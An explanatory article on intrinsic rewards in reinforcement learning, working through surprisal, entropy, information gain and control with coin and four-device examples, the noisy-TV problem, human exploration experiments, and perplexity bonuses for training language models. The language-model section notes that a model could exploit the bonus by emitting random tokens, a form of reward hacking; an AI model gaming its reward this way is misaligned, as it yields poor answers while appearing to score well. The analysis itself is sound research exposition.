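# Intrinsic motivation objectives for agents: observation entropy, empowerment and information gain

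## What an intrinsic objective is, and the measures it is built from

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually stands for a task, such as scoring points in a game or moving a robot closer to its target. An intrinsic reward depends only on the agent's own experience or beliefs, not on any task. The agent might earn it by making surprising observations, influencing what it observes, or learning something. An intrinsic objective is the aim of maximising such a reward over time.

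The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces it to a 1950 paper by Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without food or any other reward. Other experimenters found that, under some conditions, hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 1991. According to *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012), he proposed that curiosity needs no separate learning mechanism, because the one that learns to reach ordinary goals will also learn to satisfy curiosity if doing so is rewarded.

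### The agent and what it knows

At each step, an agent performs an action, A, and then receives an observation, O, from its environment. The history, h, is the record of all the agent's actions and observations so far. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action given the history.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes the environment in the same terms. In its set-up, a possible world specifies the probabilities of the next observation for every history and action. It does not specify probabilities for the actions themselves, because the agent chooses them. The agent does not know which world it is in, so it starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over the possible worlds, and revises these as the history grows. The revised probabilities are its posterior.

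Possible worlds differ in their hidden variables. A hidden variable is anything the agent has beliefs about but does not observe directly. It can be a fixed property, like the bias of a coin, or a changing state, like the position of a ball behind a screen.

A reward r arrives at every step, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the return sums rewards over time, an agent may do better by accepting a low reward now to get higher ones later. This applies to rewards for curiosity as well as to points in a game.

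### How an intrinsic reward differs from a task reward

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) illustrates the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation with two students who have the same mathematics homework, one who does it because it is interesting and one who does it for the grade. The paper also adopts a stricter criterion, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing information across stimuli, regardless of what the stimuli mean. It describes a task reward as a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience.

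One way to test whether a reward is intrinsic is to imagine swapping the labels "on" and "off" in everything an agent senses. A reward for "the light is on" would then favour the opposite behaviour, but a reward for surprise would favour the same behaviour as before, because an improbable observation stays improbable under a new name. The surprise reward does change with experience. An observation that gives a large reward the first time may give none the tenth time, when the agent has come to expect it.

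*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) adds the condition that the agent must be able to compute the reward from what it observes in its own lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. A bonus that a designer computes from a map the agent has never seen would not meet this condition.

Singh and colleagues concluded that no computational feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. They ran an automated search through many possible reward functions for those under which simulated agents scored best on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. In their view, rewards vary in how directly the rewarded behaviour affects fitness. Eating affects it directly, while play does so only through a long and uncertain chain of consequences. Barto likewise describes a continuum. This argument matters for explaining where rewards come from, but it does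 little to weaken the definition used here. A reward for entropy or information is defined without reference to food, points or any other outcome, regardless of why it evolved or why a designer chose it.

In practice, intrinsic and task rewards often appear together, usually as a weighted sum, r = αr_int + βr_ext, where r_int is the intrinsic reward and r_ext is the task reward. Setting β to zero shows what the intrinsic reward alone would lead an agent to do.

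### Why want one

The most practical reason to use an intrinsic objective is that many task rewards are sparse. In the standard benchmark video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves between rooms and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit, so an agent that tries actions at random gets almost no signal to learn from. If a reward requires twenty correct presses in a row on a two-button controller, random pressing succeeds about once in a million attempts. A designer can add intermediate rewards, but Aubret and colleagues point out that designing good ones takes expert knowledge. To reward a robot at each step for getting closer to its goal by the shortest route, the designer must already have computed that route, which is the original problem. An intrinsic reward supplies a signal at every step without that knowledge.

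Another reason to use an intrinsic objective is to teach an agent skills that outlast a single task. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) wanted agents to build hierarchies of reusable skills through activity done for its own sake, before being given a problem. Such an agent should be judged by its performance across a collection of later tasks. Schmidhuber and Barto have long disagreed about what the agent should acquire in the meantime. Schmidhuber argues for a model that predicts the world well, while Barto argues for the ability to control the environment and values prediction only because it helps with control. For example, people can't control the weather, but a forecast tells them when to carry an umbrella. Barto left the question open in 2012. It affects the choice of objective because a reward for learning and a reward for control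 can send the same agent to different places.

Some researchers have the more ambitious aim of explaining what agents in general pursue. Empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent could influence its later observations, began with this aim. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes it as an answer to the question of whether some quantity, measurable from an organism's current situation, could guide it towards survival. Wealth, status and freedom from injury all widen what a person can do, so a drive for influence might explain the desire for each. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) goes further and treats several such theories as variations on one principle, keeping possibilities as varied as some constraint allows. A principle this general may not make predictions that could fail,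 but the measures it is built from are exact, and a few coins are enough to explain them.

### Measuring uncertainty with coins

The surprisal of a single observation is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. Heads from a fair coin has probability ½, so its surprisal is 1 bit. An observation the agent was certain of has a surprisal of 0.

Entropy is expected surprisal:

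H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

The sum runs over all possible observations o. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because tails carries 3.32 bits of surprise but is rare, while heads carries only 0.15 bits. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely; with ten outcomes, this maximum is about 3.32 bits. These formulas are for variables with separate, countable values. The continuous version of entropy can fall to minus infinity.

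Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result. Before the report, the coin's entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards the listener gives probability 0.9 to one side, so 0.469 bits remain. That remainder is the conditional entropy of the coin given the report, H(coin | report): the uncertainty left in one variable, on average, once the other is known. The difference is the mutual information:

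I(coin; report) = H(coin) − H(coin | report) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin and the report provide the same amount of information about each other. It is zero when the two variables are independent.

Mutual information can also be conditioned on a third variable, and conditioning can increase it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two independent fair coins have a mutual information of 0, because neither gives any information about the other. Now suppose a card records whether they match. Anyone who has read the card can work out one coin from the other, so the mutual information given the card, I(coin 1; coin 2 | card), is 1 bit.

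A posterior is the probability distribution over a hidden variable after an observation. For example, an agent takes a coin at random from a drawer containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. The hidden variable is which coin it took, with a prior of ½ for each. The agent tosses the coin once and sees heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does so half the time, so by Bayes' rule the posterior for the two-headed coin is ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔. If the toss had shown tails, the posterior for the fair coin would have been 1.

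How far has the agent's belief moved in each case? The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures this:

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior × log₂ (posterior ÷ prior)

The sum runs over the values of the hidden variable, which are the two coins. The divergence is 0.082 bits after heads and 1 bit after tails. The order of the arguments matters. If the prior and posterior were swapped, the divergence after tails would be infinite, because the posterior gives zero probability to a coin that the prior allowed.

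Heads comes up with probability ¾ and tails with probability ¼, so before the toss the agent can expect its belief to change by ¾ × 0.082 + ¼ × 1 = 0.311 bits. This expected change is the information gain of the toss, and it equals the mutual information between the hidden variable and the toss. Kiefer derives this equality in general by rearranging the formula for mutual information. A reward for learning can therefore be written as either an average change of belief or a difference between two entropies.

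### Noise, and uncertainty that data can remove

The same drawer separates two sorts of unpredictability. Before the first toss, heads has probability ¾, and the entropy of the toss is 0.811 bits. If the agent knew which coin it held, it would still face 1 bit of uncertainty with the fair coin and none with the other, which averages to 0.5 bits. This part is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty: no amount of further data would remove it. The remaining 0.311 bits are epistemic uncertainty, which is there only because the agent does not yet know the hidden variable. Total uncertainty always divides like this:

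H(O) = H(O | hidden variable) + I(hidden variable; O)

All three terms depend on what the agent already knows, so they change as it learns. If the first toss shows tails, the agent knows it has the fair coin and has nothing more to learn about it, so the epistemic part drops to zero. But the next toss is now harder to predict, and its entropy rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit.

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Young proves that this definition and the mutual-information measure can contradict each other. His example has a hidden fair bit and two places to collect data. Every label at the first place is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit, while the label at the second place equals the bit. Someone who samples only at the first place stays a full bit uncertain about the label at the second, however much data they collect. All of that uncertainty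 is epistemic by the mutual-information measure, and one observation at the second place would remove it. Young concludes that "reducible" has no meaning until one specifies which data are available. This matters for an agent because its own actions determine which data it gets.

What counts as noise also depends on the agent's model and sensors as well as the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that adding hidden variables to a model can make learnable what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise. Better sensors can have a similar effect. For example, someone who could measure the spin and speed of a coin in the air might predict its landing quite well.

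### A room with four devices

In this example, an agent is in a room with four devices, each with two buttons. At every step, it picks a device, presses one of its buttons and observes what the device shows.

| Device | First button | Second button | Hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Light on | Light off | None |
| TV | A fresh picture, one of eight equally likely | The same: a fresh picture, one of eight | None |
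| Sealed box | The bit inside, 0 or 1 | The same bit | The bit; each value has probability ½ |
| Second lamp | On if the wiring is normal, off if reversed | Off if the wiring is normal, on if reversed | The wiring; each case has probability ½ |

The agent knows everything in this table and lacks only two facts: the bit in the box and the wiring of the second lamp. Neither ever changes. Each picture on the TV is independent of the button and of all earlier pictures, so the TV is a "noisy TV", the field's name for any endless source of unpredictable observations from which the agent learns nothing.

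That last property is an assumption we make about the agent's model. If the pictures came from a computer's pseudo-random generator with an unknown starting number, and the agent had beliefs about that number, the TV would have a hidden variable and part of its unpredictability would be epistemic. The room as described has no such number. The agent also has no task, and nobody rewards it for light or darkness, so its intrinsic reward alone determines where it goes. Rewarding surprise, control or learning leads it to different devices.

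## Rewarding surprise or observation entropy, and how randomness exploits it

In the room with four devices, an agent rewarded for surprise goes to the TV and stays there, even if it knows that the pictures are random and that it will never learn to predict them. Several related rewards have the same weakness to different degrees, but researchers keep using them because they work well in worlds without randomness.

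### Four rewards for the unexpected

The most direct of these rewards is surprisal itself. After taking action a with history h and observing o, the agent receives

r = −log₂ p(o | h, a)

If the agent's model of the world is right, the expected reward is the entropy of the next observation. If the model is wrong, the expected reward is larger:

expected surprisal = H(true) + D(true ‖ model)

"True" stands for the world's actual probabilities, and the second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far off the model is. Suppose an agent believes a coin is fair when it lands heads nine times in ten. Its expected surprisal is 1 bit per toss, made up of 0.469 bits of entropy and 0.531 bits of KL divergence. As the agent learns the coin's bias, the divergence goes to zero and the reward falls to 0.469 bits, where it stays.

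A variant of the surprise reward leaves out the action and uses p(o | h), the probability the agent gave to o before choosing what to do. The expected value of this reward is the raw observation entropy, H(O), which also includes any unpredictability that comes from the agent's own choices.

Giving a probability to every possible camera image is hard, so many systems use squared prediction error instead. A neural network makes a single prediction of the next observation, and the reward is the squared distance between that prediction and the actual observation. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a special case of surprisal. If the model's probability distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the prediction, −log p equals the squared error up to constants.

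Under squared error, the best single guess at a random quantity is its mean, so the expected error never falls below the variance. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) showed this with pairs of handwritten digits. If the first image was a 0, the second was the same image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on squared error learned to predict the repeated images, but its error on the random digits stayed high, and so did the reward. Unlike entropy, squared error also depends on scale. Doubling the contrast of the TV's pictures would quadruple the squared error but leave the entropy at 3 bits.

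Count bonuses reward rarity instead of unpredictability. A common form is β/√n(s, a), where β is a constant and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. Modirshanechi's 2023 lecture *Curiosity-driven exploration* describes a guarantee that Strehl and Littman proved for this bonus in 2008. Roughly, an agent that adds it to a task reward will, with high probability, make close to the best choice most of the time. A bonus that shrinks as 1/n has no such guarantee. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so researchers estimate a "pseudo-count" for them from a model of how common similar images have been.

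The last objective in this family is the entropy of the states visited. The agent receives a reward of −log₂ P(s) for entering state s, where P(s) is the share of its visits so far that were to s. Modirshanechi calls this reward novelty. Its average over the agent's visits is the entropy of those visits.

Novelty and count bonuses behave differently over time. If an agent has visited each of a building's ten rooms a million times, the count bonus is almost zero in every room, but novelty is still 3.32 bits because each room accounts for only a tenth of the visits.

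### Why these rewards work without randomness

If every action has a fixed result that the agent can see, a correct model would predict everything. Any surprise therefore comes from an error in the model, which experience can correct. The reward for surprise fades in familiar places, so the agent has to go somewhere new to get more. Count bonuses have the same effect without any predictions. An agent that maximises the entropy of its visits spreads them evenly across every state it can reach.

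Burda and colleagues tested how far surprise alone could take an agent. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games, with no score and no signal that a game had ended. They also compared four ways of describing the screen to the network that made the predictions:

- raw pixels
- the output of a neural network with random, fixed weights ("random features")
- a learned compression of the image
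- inverse-dynamics features, which a network learns by working out from two successive screens which action the agent took

Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Predicting the other descriptions worked much better. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent discovered 11 levels.

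The agents also learned to avoid dying, although the reward did not explicitly penalize it. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, losing the last life brings back the original wall of bricks. The agent has seen that wall many times, so seeing it again earns little reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that surprise and score often rise together because game designers show players new things as they progress. However, in a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play.

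### The noisy-TV argument

Adding randomness changes the result. The argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends on how improbable an observation was, whatever made it improbable.
2. Some observations stay improbable however much the agent learns.
3. The agent will eventually run out of things to learn.
4. The agent can keep going back to the source of the unlearnable observations.

Over a long enough period, the best policy therefore spends nearly all its time at that source. If there are several such sources, the agent picks the one with the highest entropy.

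In the room, looking into the sealed box yields 1 bit of surprise the first time and none after that, as does testing the second lamp's wiring. The TV yields 3 bits at every look. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always watches the TV has an expected return of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 bits. An agent that opens the box first and then watches the TV gets 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 bits. Opening the box first lowers the return by 2 bits whatever the discount factor, so the best policy never opens it.

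A more predictable TV only delays this. Suppose it had two pictures, one appearing nine times in ten, so that each look gave a reward of 0.469 bits. The agent would first open the box and test the wiring, for a total of 2 bits, and turn to the TV when nothing else was left. After five looks, it would have received more reward from the TV than from everything there was to learn in the room.

The agent's model of the TV is perfect, and it correctly finds the policy with the largest return, so better predictions or better planning can't solve the problem, at least while the randomness is real. The third premise is the most open to doubt. An agent with an endless supply of things to learn might never settle at a TV if learning kept giving it more surprise per step than the TV did.

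Whether the other rewards are vulnerable depends on what counts as a state. If the agent counts presses of the TV's buttons, its bonus falls as 1/√n after n presses, and it soon moves on. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in small grid worlds where agents with count bonuses reliably avoided noisy TVs. But if every picture counts as a separate state and the screen shows random pixels, pictures almost never repeat, so the bonus stays near its maximum.

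The entropy of the states visited gives an intermediate result. Once the agent knows the bit and the wiring, it can still produce 13 observations: eight pictures, two for each of the two lamps, and one for the box. The entropy is highest, at 3.70 bits, when all 13 are equally common, which requires the agent to spend 8/13 of its time, or 62%, at the TV. If the TV had a thousand pictures, that share would rise to 99.5%.

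### Where the randomness can come from

The simplest case is a TV that is already on when the agent arrives, so the agent only has to look at it to see noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes this from noise the agent triggers, for example by pressing a button on a remote control that brings up a random channel. An agent could protect itself from the first kind by ignoring whatever its actions don't affect, but that filter doesn't remove triggered noise, because pressing the button causes the new picture.

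The agent's own random choices can also act as a noisy TV. The first lamp in the room has no randomness, but if the agent tosses a coin to decide which button to press, and the reward uses p(o | h), the agent earns 1 bit of reward from the light at every step, forever. Conditioning the surprisal on the action too removes this reward completely, because the button determines the light.

A fully deterministic process, such as a TV driven by a pseudo-random generator, can still be too hard for the agent to predict. Burda and colleagues list three causes: a poor learning algorithm, a class of models that is too simple, and partial observability, where the agent can't see everything that affects what happens next. Any of these can trap the agent in the same way as true randomness. Schmidhuber (2010) stresses limited computing resources for a similar reason, and bases the reward on regularities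 that are new to the agent but that it can learn.

### A problem from 1991

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Schmidhuber proposed a controller that also builds a model of its world. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that curiosity in this paper meant an explicit desire to improve the model, while boredom was the loss of reward as its predictions improved. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, this original version used prediction error directly as the reward, and the trouble with random environments soon became clear. Schmidhuber proposed a way around this problem, also in 1991.

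Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, instead rewarded a system for the expected change over time in the reliability of its predictions. The system therefore looked for situations where it had learned to expect that it would learn something. Schmidhuber tested it in an artificial environment with random outcomes and found that it could do better than earlier systems, which gathered their training data by methods such as random search. Such an agent gets no reward from pure noise in the long run, because its predictions there never become more reliable. Researchers now call this kind of reward "learning progress".

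Raw prediction error nevertheless returned when researchers began training large neural networks with reinforcement learning. Burda and colleagues chose it because it runs easily on many machines at once. Learning progress is harder to estimate because the agent has to compare its present errors with those it would have made earlier. Hou and colleagues still describe reliable exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

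### A TV in a maze

Burda and colleagues carried out the thought experiment by putting a TV in a simulated maze. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. At each step it could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

Without a TV, agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents also rewarded for prediction error, using either random features or inverse-dynamics features, typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added the TV and an action that switched it to a random channel.

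The TV drastically slowed learning with both sets of features. Inverse-dynamics features are meant to leave out whatever the agent can't affect, but here the agent could control the TV. Some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. This failure is milder than the argument implies for agents rewarded only for surprise, but these agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the TV once they had found the goal. Mavor-Parker and colleagues saw a clearer failure in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where agents with a squared-error reward explored well without a TV but explored very little when the researchers added one that the agent could trigger.

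Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their experiments on games, so they had to design an environment to show it. This partly supports the objection that researchers built these worlds to make the agents fail, and that real tasks rarely contain anything like a TV with random channels. But commercial video games are unusually predictable, because nearly everything that moves on the screen follows simple rules.

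Outside such games, partial observability may be the more serious worry. A robot in a street can't see who is about to come round the corner or what a driver intends to do, and its sensors add noise. A busy junction that the robot can't predict is much like a TV with random channels. A surprise reward would help the robot learn the patterns the junction does have, but it would also keep the robot there long after it had learned all it could.

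Burda and colleagues found an unplanned example in *Pong*, where a curious agent controlled both paddles and learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer. The rallies eventually went on for so long that the game software broke down, cycling randomly through background colours and no longer responding to the agent's actions. This ruined the policy the agent had learned.

### Are people caught too?

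Many researchers have assumed that people would get bored with a noisy TV and look away. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the problem on 63 volunteers and analysed the results of 57. Each volunteer moved through a network of 61 states, shown as images on a screen, by clicking one of three disks below each image. Three of the states were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and volunteers had to find any goal five times.

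A path of six states led to the goals, with two trap states that sent people back. From the fourth state on the path, one disk led to a side branch of 50 more images, which contained no money. Two of the three disks there jumped to another image in the branch at random, while the third always led back to the path.

The researchers also set the probabilities so that every volunteer would reach the same goal each time, although the volunteers didn't know this. For some, that goal was worth 2 francs, so they had good reason to keep looking for something better. For others it was worth 4 francs, the highest prize, so they had no financial reason to explore further.

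The 2-franc group searched longest. Their searches did not get shorter over the four later rounds, even though they could in principle have worked out how the branch behaved and stopped going there. The 4-franc group explored much less, but some members still spent time in the random branch. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers asked volunteers to draw a map afterwards, at least three quarters of them correctly drew each link on the path towards the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path.

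Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning algorithms to the volunteers' choices. The algorithms differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise, information gain or none at all. The novelty-seeking algorithm fitted the most people, followed by the one seeking information gain. In the final round, the novelty-seeking algorithm predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that novelty best explained how people searched, in an environment where actions had fixed results. The attraction to the branch lasts partly because novelty, unlike a count bonus, depends on how rare an image is relative to the others. The branch has 50 images and each visit shows only one, so each remains rare compared with the images on the main path.

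The clearest evidence comes from only 17 people, the 4-franc group, because the 2-franc and 3-franc groups had a sensible reason to keep searching. The fitted model has about 30 parameters, and its designers present it as a summary of behaviour that may not match the mental process behind it. Unlike a screen of grey static, the branch was something people could act on to see new pictures, and Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to switching channels or scrolling through videos on social media. Hou and colleagues point to a separate experiment from 2021, in which people kept track of their own learning progress when deciding what to explore. Both findings could be right if people's strategy depends on the task, as *Novelty is not surprise* suggests. The paper suggests that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek out uncertainty instead.

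### Surprise rewards for language models

Researchers have recently begun using surprise rewards to train language models to reason. In a common method, the model writes solutions to problems, such as mathematics questions, and a program checks the final answers and rewards correct ones. During this training, the model often starts writing nearly the same solutions and stops finding new ones, a loss of variety known as entropy collapse.

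Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried a count bonus to keep the model exploring. They sorted its solutions into cells according to a numerical summary of each text, but most solutions fell into the same few cells, so the counts could hardly tell them apart. They then turned to a bonus based on perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is to a language model:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token | question, earlier tokens)

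The sum runs over the T tokens, or word fragments, of the solution, and π is the probability the model itself gave to each one. The bonus is therefore the average surprisal of the model's own output. The training reward adds the bonus to the reward r for correctness:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

The constant α scales the bonus, κ limits its size, and the weight ω normally shrinks during training. The model earns more for correct solutions that were less expected and loses the most for wrong solutions it was most confident about.

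Dai and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters. The bonus raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. Under ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, but with the bonus it remained more confident when it was correct.

The model can exploit only its own randomness here, because the question and the checking program are fixed. A model that chose each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would receive a reward of about 16.6 bits per token, more than any sensible solution could. This is like pressing the lamp's buttons by coin toss. Knowing the action would remove all of the surprise, because the solution is the action.

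Dai and colleagues warned that an unlimited bonus could encourage improbable but poor answers, so they capped it with a limit, κ, that prevents it from making up for a wrong answer. Shrinking the bonus's weight, ω, during training also mattered. When they kept ω constant, the average score was 48.2, the same as with no bonus, and the entropy of the model's output kept fluctuating instead of settling. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. These are differences of a couple of points on one small model, but they fit the view that rewarding a model for its own unpredictability helps only for a while.

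Other work also gives reasons not to treat entropy as a goal in itself. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) proposes a gentler use of entropy, weighting each solution in training in proportion to its entropy relative to the batch average. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relationship between entropy and performance varied so much between tasks that entropy predicted performance poorly on most benchmarks.

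In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper co-authored by Schmidhuber, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling the perplexity bonus curiosity. They accept that varied output can be useful, but argue that curiosity requires predictions about how the environment will respond, whereas the bonus measures only how the model writes. They describe the bonus correctly, because its expected value is the entropy of an action, not of an observation. Their objection doesn't count against the accuracy gains that Dai and colleagues report.

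Amayuelas and colleagues also describe WorldLLM, a system that comes closer to their definition. It uses a language model to write and revise hypotheses about how its environment responds to actions, and it chooses actions using only intrinsic rewards. Prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. Since WorldLLM's surprise comes from the environment, a random process could attract it just as a TV attracts an agent in a maze.

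## Separating control, learning and noise by conditioning on actions

An agent can find an observation unpredictable because it has not yet decided what to do, because it lacks some fact about the world, or because the world is random. A reward for raw observation entropy weights all three sources equally. The entropy is exactly the sum of three terms, one for each source, and this decomposition shows what a designer gains and loses by conditioning a reward on the agent's actions.

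### An identity in two steps

An agent with history h is about to act. Its policy gives probabilities for the action A, its posterior gives probabilities for the hidden variable W, and its model gives probabilities for the observation O given each combination of A and W. All the quantities below use these probabilities.

The definition of mutual information separates what the action explains from what it leaves open:

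H(O) = I(O; A) + H(O | A)

Applying the same definition to the remainder, this time with the hidden variable, gives

H(O | A) = I(O; W | A) + H(O | A, W)

Substituting this into the first equation gives the identity:

H(O) = I(O; A) + I(O; W | A) + H(O | A, W)

The first part is control, the unpredictability that disappears once the action is known. The second is learning, how much the agent can expect to learn about the hidden variable W from the observation, given its action. The third is noise, the unpredictability that remains when both the action and W are known. The split between learning and noise depends on the choice of W.

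Both steps only rearrange a definition, so the identity holds for any policy and any beliefs. By the chain rule for mutual information, control and learning add up to I(O; A, W), the information that the action and the hidden variable jointly give about the observation. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) uses the same rule to divide the influence of a control signal among its components. Control theory's versions of learning and control are observability (how much one can know about a system) and controllability (how much one can modify it), which *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) restates in terms of entropies.

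The history has to stay fixed throughout. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its action and its current state have high mutual information, because each can be inferred from the other, but the agent has no choice in either room, so it controls nothing.

### Scoring the room

The table applies the identity to the room with four devices. The agent has already picked a device and presses one of its two buttons at random, so A is the button. All values are in bits.

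| Device | Observation entropy | Control | Learning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TV | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sealed box, unopened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lamp, before the first press | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lamp, after the first press | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second lamp's bit counts as learning on the first press and as control afterward. Before the first press, the light is equally likely to come on whichever button the agent presses, so knowing the button doesn't help predict the light. The result of that press shows the agent how the buttons are wired, so it can then predict what each one will do. Raw entropy is 1 bit before and after, so it doesn't distinguish a lamp the agent doesn't understand from one it can operate.

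The change can also be gradual. Suppose the second lamp misfires one time in ten, doing the opposite of what it is wired to do. Before the first press, its 1 bit of entropy consists of 0.531 bits of learning and 0.469 bits of noise. One press makes the agent 90% sure of the wiring. Learning falls to 0.211 bits and control rises from zero to 0.320, while noise stays the same. More presses would convert nearly all of the remaining learning into control.

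Learning doesn't always lead to control. Once the agent has opened the sealed box, it can fully predict the bit inside, so control, learning and noise are all zero.

The order of the two steps matters as well. Taking the hidden variable first would give

H(O) = I(O; W) + I(O; A | W) + H(O | A, W)

The noise is the same, but the second lamp would now score 1 bit of control and no learning before the agent had touched it. In a sense this is right, because the buttons do work under either wiring. Viteri and colleagues calculate influence this way, within a fixed world, so an agent can have influence that it doesn't yet know how to use. The order used in the table instead reflects what the agent knows at each step. The agent doesn't know the wiring when it chooses a button, but it knows which button it pressed when it interprets the light. Someone who saw the light come on without knowing which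 button the agent had pressed would learn nothing about the wiring, so the learning part has to be conditional on the action.

Control also depends on the policy. An agent that presses the first lamp's "on" button nine times in ten has 0.469 bits of control over the light, and one that always presses it has none. The control part therefore measures the influence an agent exercises under its current policy. As Belikov notes, this cannot exceed the influence the agent could have with the best action probabilities.

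### Two ways of conditioning on actions

Researchers describe two different operations as conditioning on actions, and they remove different parts of the entropy.

Forecasting the observation with the action already known gives the surprisal reward −log₂ p(o | h, a). If the agent's model is right, the expected reward is H(O | A), which is the sum of the learning and noise terms. The control term is gone, so the agent is no longer rewarded for its own coin tosses, but it still gets 3 bits for every look at the TV.

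Viteri and colleagues prove that the remaining attraction can lead an agent to skip an informative action. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off for good. Or it can play with the display, which shows a digit that depends on the button pressed and a colour chosen at random. Either choice brings 2 bits of surprisal at the first step. After that, the random colour adds another bit each time the display updates, while a display that is off adds nothing. With this reward, every optimal policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor.

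Forecasting with the action known is enough when all the options are equally noisy. *Learning to Acquire Information* (2017) assumes equal noise to simplify the search for informative observations, because the observation with the highest entropy is then also the most informative. The assumption holds when observations are deterministic, which helps explain why surprise rewards did so well in video games. It fails in the room, where the TV has 3 bits of noise and the other devices have none.

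The other operation is to subtract H(O | A) from H(O), which leaves only control. For a single step, the reward is

r = log₂ p(o | h, a) − log₂ p(o | h)

The reward is positive when the action made the observation more likely. On the TV, every picture has probability ⅛ whether or not the button is known, so the reward is zero at every step. Kiefer describes the average of this reward as the variety of the agent's observations minus the variety the agent does not control.

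Subtraction removes the reward for noise, but it also removes the reward for learning. Opening the box earns nothing, and neither does the first press of the second lamp. The agent may still learn something in order to gain control later. If the room contained only the box, the TV and the second lamp, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would go to the second lamp. It would get nothing for the first press and 1 bit for each one after that, a return of 9 bits. If the room also contained the ordinary lamp, the agent would choose that instead, for a return of 10 bits, and would never find out how the second lamp was wired. It wouldn't open the box in either case, because the bit inside doesn't help it control anything.

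The maximum occupancy principle, another of the theories Kiefer compares, rewards an agent for keeping both its actions and their results varied. If the two are weighted equally, the reward for each step is H(A) + H(O | A), which adds the term that a control reward subtracts. An agent pressing buttons at random would get 1 bit for the lamp and 4 bits for the TV.

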